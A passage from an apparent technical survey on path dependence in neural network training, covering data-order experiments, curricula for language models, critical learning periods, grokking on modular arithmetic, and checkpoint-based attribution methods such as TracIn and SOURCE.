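In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 9973, so that sums start again from 0 when they reach 9973. The training set contained 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. Four runs used the same pairs, starting parameters and settings, but the pairs came in a different order each time.

| Order of the pairs $(a,b)$ | Test accuracy | Share of the gradient due to order |
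|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder when $a$ is divided by 99, then by $a$ | 99.5% at epoch 487 | 83% |
| One random shuffle, repeated every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 | 84% |
| A new random shuffle every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | 87% |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs | 89% |

Guessing would score 0.01 per cent. With new shuffles, the model memorised the training pairs without learning to add, and when the pairs were sorted by answer, it did not learn even the training pairs.

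LeDoux proposes that reshuffling the data mostly cancels the entanglement terms, which are the parts of each gradient that depend on the previous batch. With a fixed order, the same terms repeat every epoch and add up, which can help or harm depending on the order.

To measure the effect of order, LeDoux recorded the mean gradient $g$ over a real epoch, returned to the parameters at the start of that epoch, and ran three more epochs from there with new shuffles. The average gradient of those three epochs gives a direction $u$, scaled to length 1, that depends little on order. The real gradient then splits into two parts at right angles:

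$$g_{\text{content}}=(u\cdot g)\,u,\qquad g_{\text{ordering}}=g-g_{\text{content}}.$$

The last column of the table shows the size of the ordering part. These figures don't mean that order determined 85 per cent of what the models learned, because the ordering part includes all the random variation between shuffles. That variation can point in millions of directions, while the content part has only one. The ordering part's share was also about the same in successful and failed runs.

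The internal structure of the trained models is better evidence. Networks can solve this kind of task by arranging the numbers around circles, and a frequency of 101 means that the numbers from 0 to 9972 go round the circle 101 times. Numbers about 98.7 apart land in the same place, and that gap is close to the spacing of 99 in the sorted list. This frequency was the strongest in the sorted run by the third epoch, and the finished model's 14 strongest frequencies all belonged to a series built by doubling it. It was also the strongest with all six seeds that LeDoux tried, although each seed gave a different set of training pairs and one run stalled at 20 to 25 per cent accuracy. Training on the repeated random shuffle produced other frequencies.

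So two models with the same training pairs and the same accuracy learned different internal solutions because the pairs came in a different order. This is path dependence of the final model. An influence function would not identify the cause, because the spacing of 99 is a property of the whole sequence and removing any one pair would leave it intact.

The effect on accuracy is harder to generalise. When LeDoux used a modulus of 97 and trained on about a quarter of the pairs, new shuffles also worked, taking 253 epochs on average compared with 230 for either fixed order. With weaker weight decay, new shuffles took 1,776 epochs and the repeated shuffle took 1,206, but order still changed only the speed. For the larger modulus, LeDoux ran the new shuffles with one seed, and the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by epoch 5,000, so we don't know whether that run would have caught up on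 a longer schedule. Changing the order also changed which pairs shared a batch, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. Modular addition is also an unusually favourable task, because any fixed shuffle of numbers on a cycle contains some useful frequencies, and there is no reason to expect the same of a fixed shuffle of web pages.

Shumailov and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that an adversary can degrade or manipulate a model by reordering its training data without changing any example.

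### Curricula for language models

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur ran thousands of ordering experiments for *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021). According to LeDoux, they found only marginal benefits on clean data when training ran to convergence, and attributed most of the benefits to the changing size of the data set. LeDoux objects that they reshuffled the data within each stage, which would cancel the effects of a fixed order.

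A curriculum can also help by keeping poor documents out of the early part of training, which is an effect of selection, not order. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained 500-million-parameter language models on 10 billion tokens of web text, sorted from easy to hard by measures such as length, readability and vocabulary variety. With most of these measures, sorting raised the average score on eight benchmarks for about the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then shrank, and by the end the models were level with the one trained on shuffled text or slightly ahead, so sorting mainly made learning faster.

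Some of the curricula did best before the end of training, perhaps because the documents that came last were noisy as well as hard. Zhang and colleagues took three of these curricula, kept only the documents used before the peak, shuffled them and trained again. The models trained on the shuffled documents beat the ordinary baseline, so leaving out the hardest documents helped. But they did worse than models trained on the same documents in curriculum order, so the order helped as well.

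That comparison concerns the peak, but another experiment by Zhang and colleagues better tests whether the benefit lasts. Two models trained on the same 10 billion tokens, one with the data ordered by vocabulary variety and the other with it shuffled. Both then trained on the same 10 billion new tokens in shuffled order. The model that had started with the curriculum scored 2.6 per cent higher. Starting the second phase from the curriculum's best checkpoint raised the gain to 3.5 per cent, but that model had skipped the hardest documents, so the gain reflects which documents it trained on as well as their order. The same is true of the gain of about 3.1 per cent in their longest run, which began from the same checkpoint and continued to 100 billion tokens. They repeated several of their other settings but not these comparisons. They also kept the learning rate constant, while most large models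 finish training with a falling one.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters for much longer, each on the same 300 billion tokens. They either shuffled the passages or sorted them by the age at which people learn the words, the frequency of the words, or the variety of verbs. For the 14-million-parameter models, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five phases. The sequence of phases was the same for every data order, but the curricula changed how long the models spent in each phase and which passages they were trained on during it.

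The differences at the end of training depended on model size. In models with up to 160 million parameters trained on shuffled data, the output layer deteriorated late in training. Its weights became concentrated in a few directions, and the loss began to rise. The sorted runs largely avoided this. By 410 million parameters the gap had mostly disappeared, and at 1 billion parameters, where only two orders were compared, the differences were smaller than in the small models.

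Some differences in grammar scores also remained at the end of training. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average across model sizes, but it didn't help at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Only the two smallest sizes were trained with more than one seed, and scores on narrow tests like these can vary a lot between seeds.

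These lasting differences may also come from the end of the curriculum rather than its beginning. Sorting by word frequency put more computer code early and more web text late, so the final models had read different kinds of text most recently. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order in a small model, much of the accuracy advantage disappeared. The direction therefore mattered, but reversing the order changes both the beginning and the end.

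The effect of data order doesn't always shrink as models get larger. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) compared ordered with random data for models of 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and ordered data gave better average results at every size. The effect may scale differently for different ordering methods, so the narrowing in the Pythia models might not apply to other curricula.

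Average performance can also hide changes in which languages a model predicts well. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, trained small models on 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order. For one group of models, sentences of three to eight words came in random order. The other group followed a curriculum that started with three-word sentences and increased the length one word at a time, with a few shorter sentences mixed in. They then ranked the languages by how well each group predicted them. The rankings with and without the curriculum were generally less alike than the rankings from different random seeds. For one type of network, the correlation between the rankings with and without the curriculum was only 0.036 on short sentences.

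The curriculum therefore changed the finished models more than seed variation did. But its last stage, which continued until the models stopped improving, consisted mostly of eight-word sentences. Training every model on mixed sentences in a final stage would show how much of the difference came from the early simple sentences.

### The same data at a different time

An experimenter can also move one block of data instead of sorting the whole dataset. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), researchers inserted the same high-quality data into a different tenth of training in each run, and the final loss depended on its position. To predict the best position, they measured a finished model's loss on the batches it had seen at each point in training. The best position was where this loss was lowest, which with some learning-rate schedules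 was well before the end of training.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also found that the best timing depends on how the learning rate changes during training. Adding more curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best result when the learning rate stayed constant and then dropped. The same change slightly lowered the score when the learning rate declined gradually along a cosine curve. The report tentatively suggests that the gradual decline left the learning rate too low for the model to adapt to the new mix.

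Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, found a case where early data had the larger effect. They inserted a block of non-language data into the language training of a 135-million-parameter model, either at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. The block listed operations that add symbols to a stack or take the top one off, and the model had to predict what was left. They then fine-tuned each model on questions that require several linked facts.

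The block helped most at the start, less in the middle and not at all at the end. In the main comparison, which used nine combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the early block raised the score on the most affected benchmark by up to 3.9 points, although the loss on ordinary text was about the same. The advantage lasted through billions of tokens of language training. A block at the end might do badly because the model has no time to recover its language skills, but this can't explain why a block a quarter of the way through helped less than one at the start.

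The benefit also depended on the details of the task. It disappeared when Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which the oldest symbol leaves first. In a separate test without language training in between, they shuffled the values inside each weight matrix after the stack phase. This preserved the sizes of the weights but removed much of the benefit, so the early phase had done more than set the weights to a convenient scale. The study used only small models, but the bracket-language experiment in the previous section also found a lasting average benefit from an artificial first phase, in a model with 3 billion parameters.

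Memorised answers fade more than this. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) added test translations to language models' training data at different times. In one case the exposure raised the translation score by about 70 points on a 100-point scale, and about 40 of those points remained after roughly 100,000 more steps. Late exposure produced a smaller jump but a larger final effect, and spreading the test items evenly through training had the largest effect. In fine-tuning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) likewise found that harmful examples had little effect on the final model if they all came at the start.

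The effect of early training data can fade and later return. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models trained on test questions with models that were not. The gap in accuracy was large just after that exposure and closed as training continued. Post-training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions or solve problems, then widened the gap to more than 2 per cent in all but one case. An investigator who tested the model just before post-training could have concluded that the early exposure no longer mattered.

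### Temporary defects in early data

Temporarily degrading the training data directly tests whether early data has lasting effects, because every network finishes on the same clean data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), image classifiers were trained first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. The longer the blur lasted, the lower the final accuracy tended to be. A short period of blur did the most damage at around epoch 30 and had little or no effect later. Temporarily turning the pictures upside down or scrambling the labels did no lasting harm. The networks could apparently revise their later layers more easily than the basic visual features they had learned from blurred pictures.

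A temporary defect in one part of the input can also determine which part the network uses. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks that received the left and right halves of a picture through separate pathways, with one half blurred at first. After another 180 epochs of training without the blur, the units could still depend almost entirely on the half that had been sharp from the start. Deeper networks had more severe permanent damage. This fits Hebbar and Hubinger's suggestion that a feature learned early can keep alternatives from developing.

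Early data can cause problems even when they are undamaged. Engineers who receive new data often continue training an existing model instead of starting again, which is called a warm start. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) found that, when data are plentiful, warm-started neural networks generalise worse than networks trained from scratch on all the data. Ash and Adams reduced the problem by shrinking the old parameters towards zero and adding a little noise before continuing.

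Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced both effects in one set-up and found that much of the damage came from the learning rate, which started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent every epoch. After 100 epochs of defective data it would be about 0.005, so the model would train on the clean data in steps a twentieth of their original size. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the start of the clean data, the gap in accuracy disappeared for warm starts and almost disappeared for degraded images.

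These lasting effects therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the early data. The learning rate can't fully explain them, however, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period in a simpler network with a fixed learning rate. Networks that reach equal accuracy after the learning rate is reset may also still differ. When Pawlak degraded the early images of only some classes, overall accuracy could remain high while the network kept confusing those classes with others. Pawlak adds that resetting the learning rate helps less with such defects.

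### Early training and later learning in language models

The evidence for similar effects in language models is mixed. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models spent the first half of training on different data and the second half on the same English text. When the model was small relative to the amount of data, starting on other material consistently left it worse at English. The effect remained when model size and data increased together. The early data therefore had a lasting effect, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of order, because the runs also differed in which data they used.

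Long training can also reduce plasticity, the ability to learn new material. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports this for language models after extended pretraining. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that larger models lose plasticity later, but that the delay grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The loss occurred even when the mix of data stayed the same, so a change of data is not the only cause.

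Retraining from scratch isn't necessarily better, though. In the continued-pretraining experiments of *FIRE* (2026), a longer first phase led to worse results in the second, but models with all their parameters reset did not beat models that kept them.

Language learning is another test, because people who start a second language later usually learn it less well. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) finds no such effect in the speech model HuBERT, and notes that text models show it only when researchers deliberately reduce their plasticity. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) connects its results for text models to the familiar facts that learning one language helps them with the next and that they easily forget the first.

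### Traces of a forgotten phase

Forgetting may be less complete than it looks. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted from abroad. In the German-to-French case, the model's accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent within 4,000 updates, about what the system could achieve without usable sound. Its accuracy on French ended at 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model trained only on French.

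After the switch from German to French, the models' earliest four layers still organised German speech more like a German model than a French-only model did, although the first language had made no lasting difference by the ordinary measure. The similarity to the German model levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French and then persisted. Models that had switched languages also relearned their first language 14 per cent faster than models never trained on it learned it. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a model that had not switched removed a significant part of this advantage. Early training on a related language left some of the same traces, but the relearning advantage was larger for the language the model had been trained on.

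An explanation of the model's French accuracy would attribute almost nothing to the German phase. That phase's effect appears only when someone measures the internal layers or trains the model on German again.

A finished model may contain information about when it learned things. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model in six stages and found that its average activations on material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training. An investigator who could find this line's direction using data with known training dates might be able to estimate when a model saw other material. But the date alone wouldn't show whether seeing that material at another time would have changed the model.

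## Does grokking show that behaviour is fixed early?

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, can support opposite conclusions about path dependence. The network first memorises its examples, then discards that solution when it learns the rule behind them, which suggests that early training mattered little. But with some training recipes, some runs learn the rule and others never do, so something early in training may have decided the outcome.

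### From memorising to adding

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97, using part of each table for training and the rest for testing. In their most dramatic run, which used half the table for training, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took almost a million to catch up. It took longer to catch up when the training set was smaller. On a task about combining permutations, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, removing 1 per cent of the data increased the median catch-up time by 40 to 50 per cent.

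Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs and strong weight decay. The finished network places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation. Its score for each candidate answer $c$ is close to a sum of waves,

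$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\Big),$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ are positive and the frequencies $k$ in the main run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every wave peaks at the right answer, but one wave alone can't pick it out. With $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 99.8 per cent of the top score, because 8 steps of 14/113 of a turn come to almost exactly one full turn. If all five waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer only about 1.4.

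Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for the circuit in earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss keeps only those frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the circuit works by itself. The excluded loss removes them and measures how well the rest of the network fits the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
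| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The memorised solution needs larger weights than the circuit, so weight decay favours the circuit and eventually removes the memorised solution. The jump in test accuracy comes during this removal, after the circuit has formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same three phases in networks that learn other group operations.

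Both of these measurements require knowledge of the finished network. Nobody could have computed the restricted loss at epoch 3,000 without knowing which frequencies the network would end up using, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. For other tasks, there may be nothing to measure. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, tracked a network that learned to tell ordered from disordered snapshots of a simple model of a magnet, and found that its internal features did not develop during the plateau.

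Researchers have since reported grokking during the pretraining and fine-tuning of large transformers, according to *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026). The experiments most relevant to path dependence still use small networks and artificial tasks.

### Two readings of the same curve

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger gave late reorganisation as a reason to expect low path dependence, and grokking can be read as an example of it. An evaluator who inspected the network during the plateau would have found a lookup table and drawn the wrong conclusion about the final model.

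The case for this reading is stronger if grokking is a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits this account to Varma and colleagues, who used it to predict "ungrokking" and then observed it. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller data set. The current data and the weight decay determine which circuit wins, as they would if the path didn't matter.

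On the other reading, early conditions decide whether a network generalises and what solution it reaches. The timeline of Nanda and colleagues gives this some support too. The circuit began to form at epoch 1,400, about a tenth of the way to the end of cleanup, so the transition started much earlier than the accuracy curve suggests. Initial conditions also have a known effect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. They could induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminate it on arithmetic. One way to do so is to control the size of the initial weights.

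Hebbar and Hubinger also sketch a case that combines the two readings. Two runs reach different solutions, and a grokking-like route leads from one solution to the other, but training stops before either run takes it. The training recipe would then be path dependent if an engineer stopped at that point, but much less so if they continued.

These readings partly concern different outcomes: whether a network groks, when it does so, and which of several algorithms it ends up with. The evidence is different for each.

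### Whether a network groks

The smallest known intervention on this outcome changes only the rounding of numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, and so does adding 1 again. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Splitting a sum between several processor threads changes the order of the additions.

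In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) used this to nudge a transformer with 11,856 parameters learning to add modulo 10. The two runs in each pair had the same starting parameters, training examples and batch order, and differed only in thread count or processor type. Ootani counted a run as having grokked if its best accuracy on held-out sums reached 70 per cent. The last column gives the number of flips expected if the outcomes of paired runs were unrelated, calculated from the two success rates.

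| Change | Seeds | Grokked before and after | Seeds that flipped | Flips if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CPU thread to four | 300 | 74 and 81 | 49 | About 115 |
| CPU to GPU | 100 | 86 and 85 | 19 | About 25 |

Changing the thread count moved one seed's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0 and another's from 25 per cent to 100. But neither the thread count nor the device had a detectable effect on the overall success rate. With 95 per cent confidence, any shift was below about 7 percentage points for the thread count and about 10 for the device.

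Changing the thread count produced less than half the flips expected between unrelated runs, so the seed's data split and batch order kept much of their influence. Changing the device produced closer to the number expected between unrelated runs, but this result is less certain because the number of device flips ranged from 8 to 23 as Ootani moved the pass mark between 60 and 80 per cent.

For an individual run, this is an extreme form of path dependence. But Ootani's task has only 100 possible sums, so the held-out sets were small. The networks also showed only a brief gap between training and test accuracy, unlike the long plateau that Power and colleagues found. Ootani does not claim that rounding would matter as much in a large model, where its effects might average out.

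The recipe had a much larger effect on the success rate than rounding did. With ten or more seeds at each setting, 20 per cent of runs grokked without weight decay, 90 per cent with a decay of 0.1 and none with a decay of 1. The amount of data mattered as much, since on a harder task with four inputs, 4 of 10 runs grokked with 2,000 training examples and all 10 did with 3,000. Ootani also describes how easily one can be misled by single runs or small samples. A change of thread count once appeared to cut the success rate from 95 to 55 per cent, but the effect vanished in the paired comparison.

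Starting parameters can also determine the outcome. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 networks to judge whether two numbers were both odd or both even, as opposed to one of each. Every network used the same full training set at every step, so data order had no effect. Only 177 reached 95 per cent test accuracy by epoch 10,000, when training ended. Some of the others might have reached it later, so this experiment does not distinguish networks that would never generalise from slow ones.

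The gradient and Hessian of a network that has grokked can help predict how its answers would shift after a small change in the data. They can't be used to explain why it generalised when its paired run did not, because that difference started with rounding rather than with any training example. The final Hessian also doesn't show that the run once passed close to the boundary between generalising and not generalising, unless that boundary is still nearby.

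The amount of data poses a different problem, because here the training examples do affect whether a network generalises. Removing 1,000 of the 3,000 examples from Ootani's harder task would lower the success rate from 10 in 10 to 4 in 10. But in a network that has grokked, the training examples have tiny gradients, so their damped influence scores would probably add up to a small change. That sum would predict a network that generalises slightly worse, whereas six of ten retrained networks would not generalise.

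### When a network groks

Given that a network groks, the recipe mostly determines how long it takes. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted their times with the formula

$$T_{\text{grok}}\approx\frac{C}{D^{2.04}\,\lambda^{0.64}\,\sqrt{\eta}\,H^{0.27}},$$

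where $D$ is the fraction of the table in the training set, $\lambda$ the weight decay, $\eta$ the learning rate, $H$ the width of the network and $C$ a constant. Doubling the data makes grokking about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time.

To measure the effect of random starting parameters, Kataria repeated ten of the combinations with five seeds each. Initialisation explained only about 1 to 2 per cent of the variance in log grokking time. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 8 per cent of the mean.

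That small share partly reflects how much Kataria varied everything else. The average times of the ten repeated settings ranged from 300 steps to about 13,000, so a difference of 8 per cent between seeds adds little to the total variance. If an engineer fixed the recipe and the data, the seed would account for all the remaining variance. The seed's effect also varied between settings. Kataria gives 18 per cent as the largest standard deviation, for a setting close to the boundary where networks stop grokking. But the table of results includes a fast setting with a mean of 350 steps and a standard deviation of 238, or 68 per cent of the mean, in which one of the five seeds did not grok.

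"Initialisation" here means the random draw from a fixed distribution. Changing the distribution has a much larger effect. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, multiplied the initial weights by a constant and found that the delay grew almost linearly with it. At every scale, though, the values in the network's internal representations of the numbers ended in the same two clusters, around +0.4 and −0.4. The initial scale therefore affected when grokking happened but not this feature of the result. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* reports that an architectural change, moving the normalisation layers, also strongly changes the speed of grokking.

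Lin and Wang tested how the effect of an intervention depends on its timing. They saved the full state of each run at points along the plateau, changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it and let training continue. In the odd-and-even task, the changes were only 1 to 5 per cent of the usual weight decay. They ran almost 240,000 of these interventions across this and two other tasks, starting from 70 original runs.

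Early in the plateau, these changes to weight decay did not consistently speed up or delay generalisation. Later in the plateau, the higher the weight decay, the sooner the model generalised. In one example run on the odd-and-even task, this ordering emerged around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. The measures of Nanda and colleagues, adapted to the task, could be used to predict generalisation only about 50 epochs ahead.

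Lin and Wang also compared the altered runs with the originals when each first reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and measured the barrier in test loss between them. Early changes could leave a large barrier, but the barrier shrank towards zero for later changes, even though these still affected timing. An early change could therefore send a run to a different solution, while a late one mostly changed when the run reached the same region. In the modular addition task, barriers were already low well before the timing effects became orderly, so the two need not happen together.

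Later changes might produce smaller barriers just because the runs have less time left to drift apart. The evidence against this comes from three runs in which Lin and Wang compared changes made only 500 epochs apart and followed the results for thousands of epochs. Only the earlier changes sent training in visibly different directions, at least in the two-dimensional projection they plotted. A larger limitation is that, for the odd-and-even task, they kept only the 105 of 1,000 runs that had a long plateau and a sharp transition, and analysed the first 30 of those. They found the same overall pattern for modular addition, where they used 16 seeds without any selection.

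An explanation from the final parameters loses the date of the transition entirely. If two runs reach the same parameters at epochs 5,000 and 10,000, their gradients and Hessians are identical. The derivation of the influence function can be adapted to ask about weight decay instead of a training example. For a loss $J(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the slope at the minimum is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta^\star)+\lambda\theta^\star=0$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

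$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\lambda}=-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\theta^\star,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. This describes how the finished weights would shift if the decay were slightly stronger. It contains no time variable, so it can't show that stronger decay would have brought generalisation forward by thousands of epochs. The AdamW optimiser used in these experiments also applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the formula would be only approximate for them.

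For late changes of the kind Lin and Wang made, this loss may not matter. The altered and original runs end up in the same low-loss region, so an explanation based on the final parameters could be much the same for both. The loss does matter when training stops at a fixed epoch. If a change delays generalisation from epoch 9,000 to epoch 11,000 and the engineer stops at 10,000, the change leaves the engineer with a model that hasn't generalised.

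### Which algorithm a network ends with

Two networks can learn to add perfectly using different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two main methods in networks trained to add modulo 59. Both methods place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The Clock method adds the two angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. This requires the network to multiply its inputs, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The Pizza method instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. So does 8 + 8, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 lies at 8 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Each answer corresponds to one such line, so the network only has to find the line closest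 to the midpoint.

The weakness of this method is pairs on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores reflect this:

$$Q^{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q^{\text{Pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

with $w$ the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The extra factor makes the network less certain as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent.

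The architecture largely determined which method a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how strongly the attention mechanism could respond to its input, from not at all to fully. Weak attention led to Pizza and strong attention to Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary that also depended on the network's width. Near such a boundary, a small change in the set-up can change the algorithm without changing the accuracy. Zhong and colleagues report that initialisation can matter too. Networks also learned methods other than these two, as only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clear circles.

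How different the methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Relabelling the inputs makes the neurons of a Pizza network look like those of simpler networks. At this level there is only one algorithm, and the training path or the architecture affects only the details of how it is implemented.

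Manning-Coe and colleagues compared networks that had grokked with networks that had learned steadily. They kept the data, architecture and weight decay the same and changed only the scale of the initial weights. In modular addition, neurons in both kinds of network each responded mostly to a single frequency. The averages were 0.43 for grokking and 0.53 for steady learning, on a scale where about 0.5 indicates one frequency per neuron. In the magnet task, both kinds relied on the energy of the snapshot.

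The encoding of these features could differ a great deal. Some steadily trained addition networks kept their accuracy after losing far more of their weights than grokked networks could. Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove more of a steadily trained network when its initial weights were smaller, but the initial scale made no clear difference among grokked networks. The steadily trained networks' advantage disappeared when the batch size was raised from 64 to 200, and the magnet task showed no such pattern. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of grokking from that of the initial weights, because they induced grokking by changing those weights. "The same features" is also a broad category here, because measuring how sharply each neuron is tuned to one frequency does not show that two networks use the same frequencies. LeDoux found in experiments with sorted sums that they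 need not.

Of the three outcomes, the finished model contains the most information about this one. Zhong and colleagues could tell Clock from Pizza using gradients, but not the kind used in influence functions. Theirs measured how the score for an answer responds to each of the two input numbers. A Pizza network uses only the midpoint, so the two gradients should be the same. Their similarity was 99.4 per cent in the main Pizza example and 33.4 per cent in the Clock example.

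Those gradients can be used to identify the algorithm but not to explain why the network learned it. Both algorithms were learned from the same training task, and the outcome depended on the strength of attention, the width or the initial weights. Influence functions do not score any of these factors. An investigator could find the attention strength and width in the model's design, but would have to train other versions to learn that they were decisive. Curvature may not help much either. Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relation between how far a network could be compressed and its local learning coefficient, a measure of how flat the loss is around the final parameters.

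## Do methods that follow the whole training run do better?

An influence function uses only the end of a training run, but engineers often save checkpoints along the way, and some keep enough records to replay every step. Methods that use these records can predict the effect of removing data far better than influence functions can, especially when training is short or comes in stages. Their predictions become less reliable as the run gets longer, and in a recent test on the full pretraining of a small language model they were hardly better than chance. Predictions that are accurate for one run may also be useless for another run of the same recipe.

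### Adding up gradients at checkpoints

Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced the simplest of these methods, TracIn, in 2020. When a training example takes part in a step, it pushes the parameters a little. This immediately changes the model's behaviour on a query by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these changes over the run. Few engineers save every step, so the practical version uses a handful of checkpoints. Bae and colleagues write it as

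$$\sum_{k=1}^{C}\eta_k\,\nabla f(z_q,\hat\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta_k),$$

where $\hat\theta_k$ stands for the parameters at the $k$-th of $C$ checkpoints. With two checkpoints, a learning rate of 0.1 and dot products of 3 and −1, the score is 0.2.

An example can have a high TracIn score even if the finished model fits it perfectly, because TracIn also counts its gradients from earlier in training. But TracIn adds up only the immediate effects of the example's updates. It leaves out how later training changes those effects, which the unrolled formula tracks with one factor per step. An update near the start therefore counts as much as an equal update in the last step. Bae and colleagues note that TracIn's connection to retraining is unclear, although it has worked well for finding mislabelled examples and choosing fine-tuning data.

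Using more of the run does not guarantee better results. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 synthetic tasks to make predictions from tables of data. They ranked the tasks with influence functions and with TracIn, then retrained without each method's top 10 per cent. Removing the tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered performance on real data sets by 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing TracIn's top tasks lowered it by 0.005. The influence functions used only the final model, but they accounted for curvature, which TracIn ignores. Differences this small could be partly due to chance. In Bae and colleagues' tests, influence functions also did better than TracIn on models trained almost to convergence, but TracIn did better on models that stopped after three passes through noisy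 data.

### Dividing the run into segments

Bae and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, estimates what later training does to a push without replaying every step. It divides the run into segments and treats the curvature, and each example's gradient, as constant within a segment. Suppose a segment has $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a push from before the segment shrinks to $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ of its size. Pushes during the segment build up to the example's gradient times

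$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

The table shows both quantities for a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column gives the factor that an influence function with damping of 0.1 would use.

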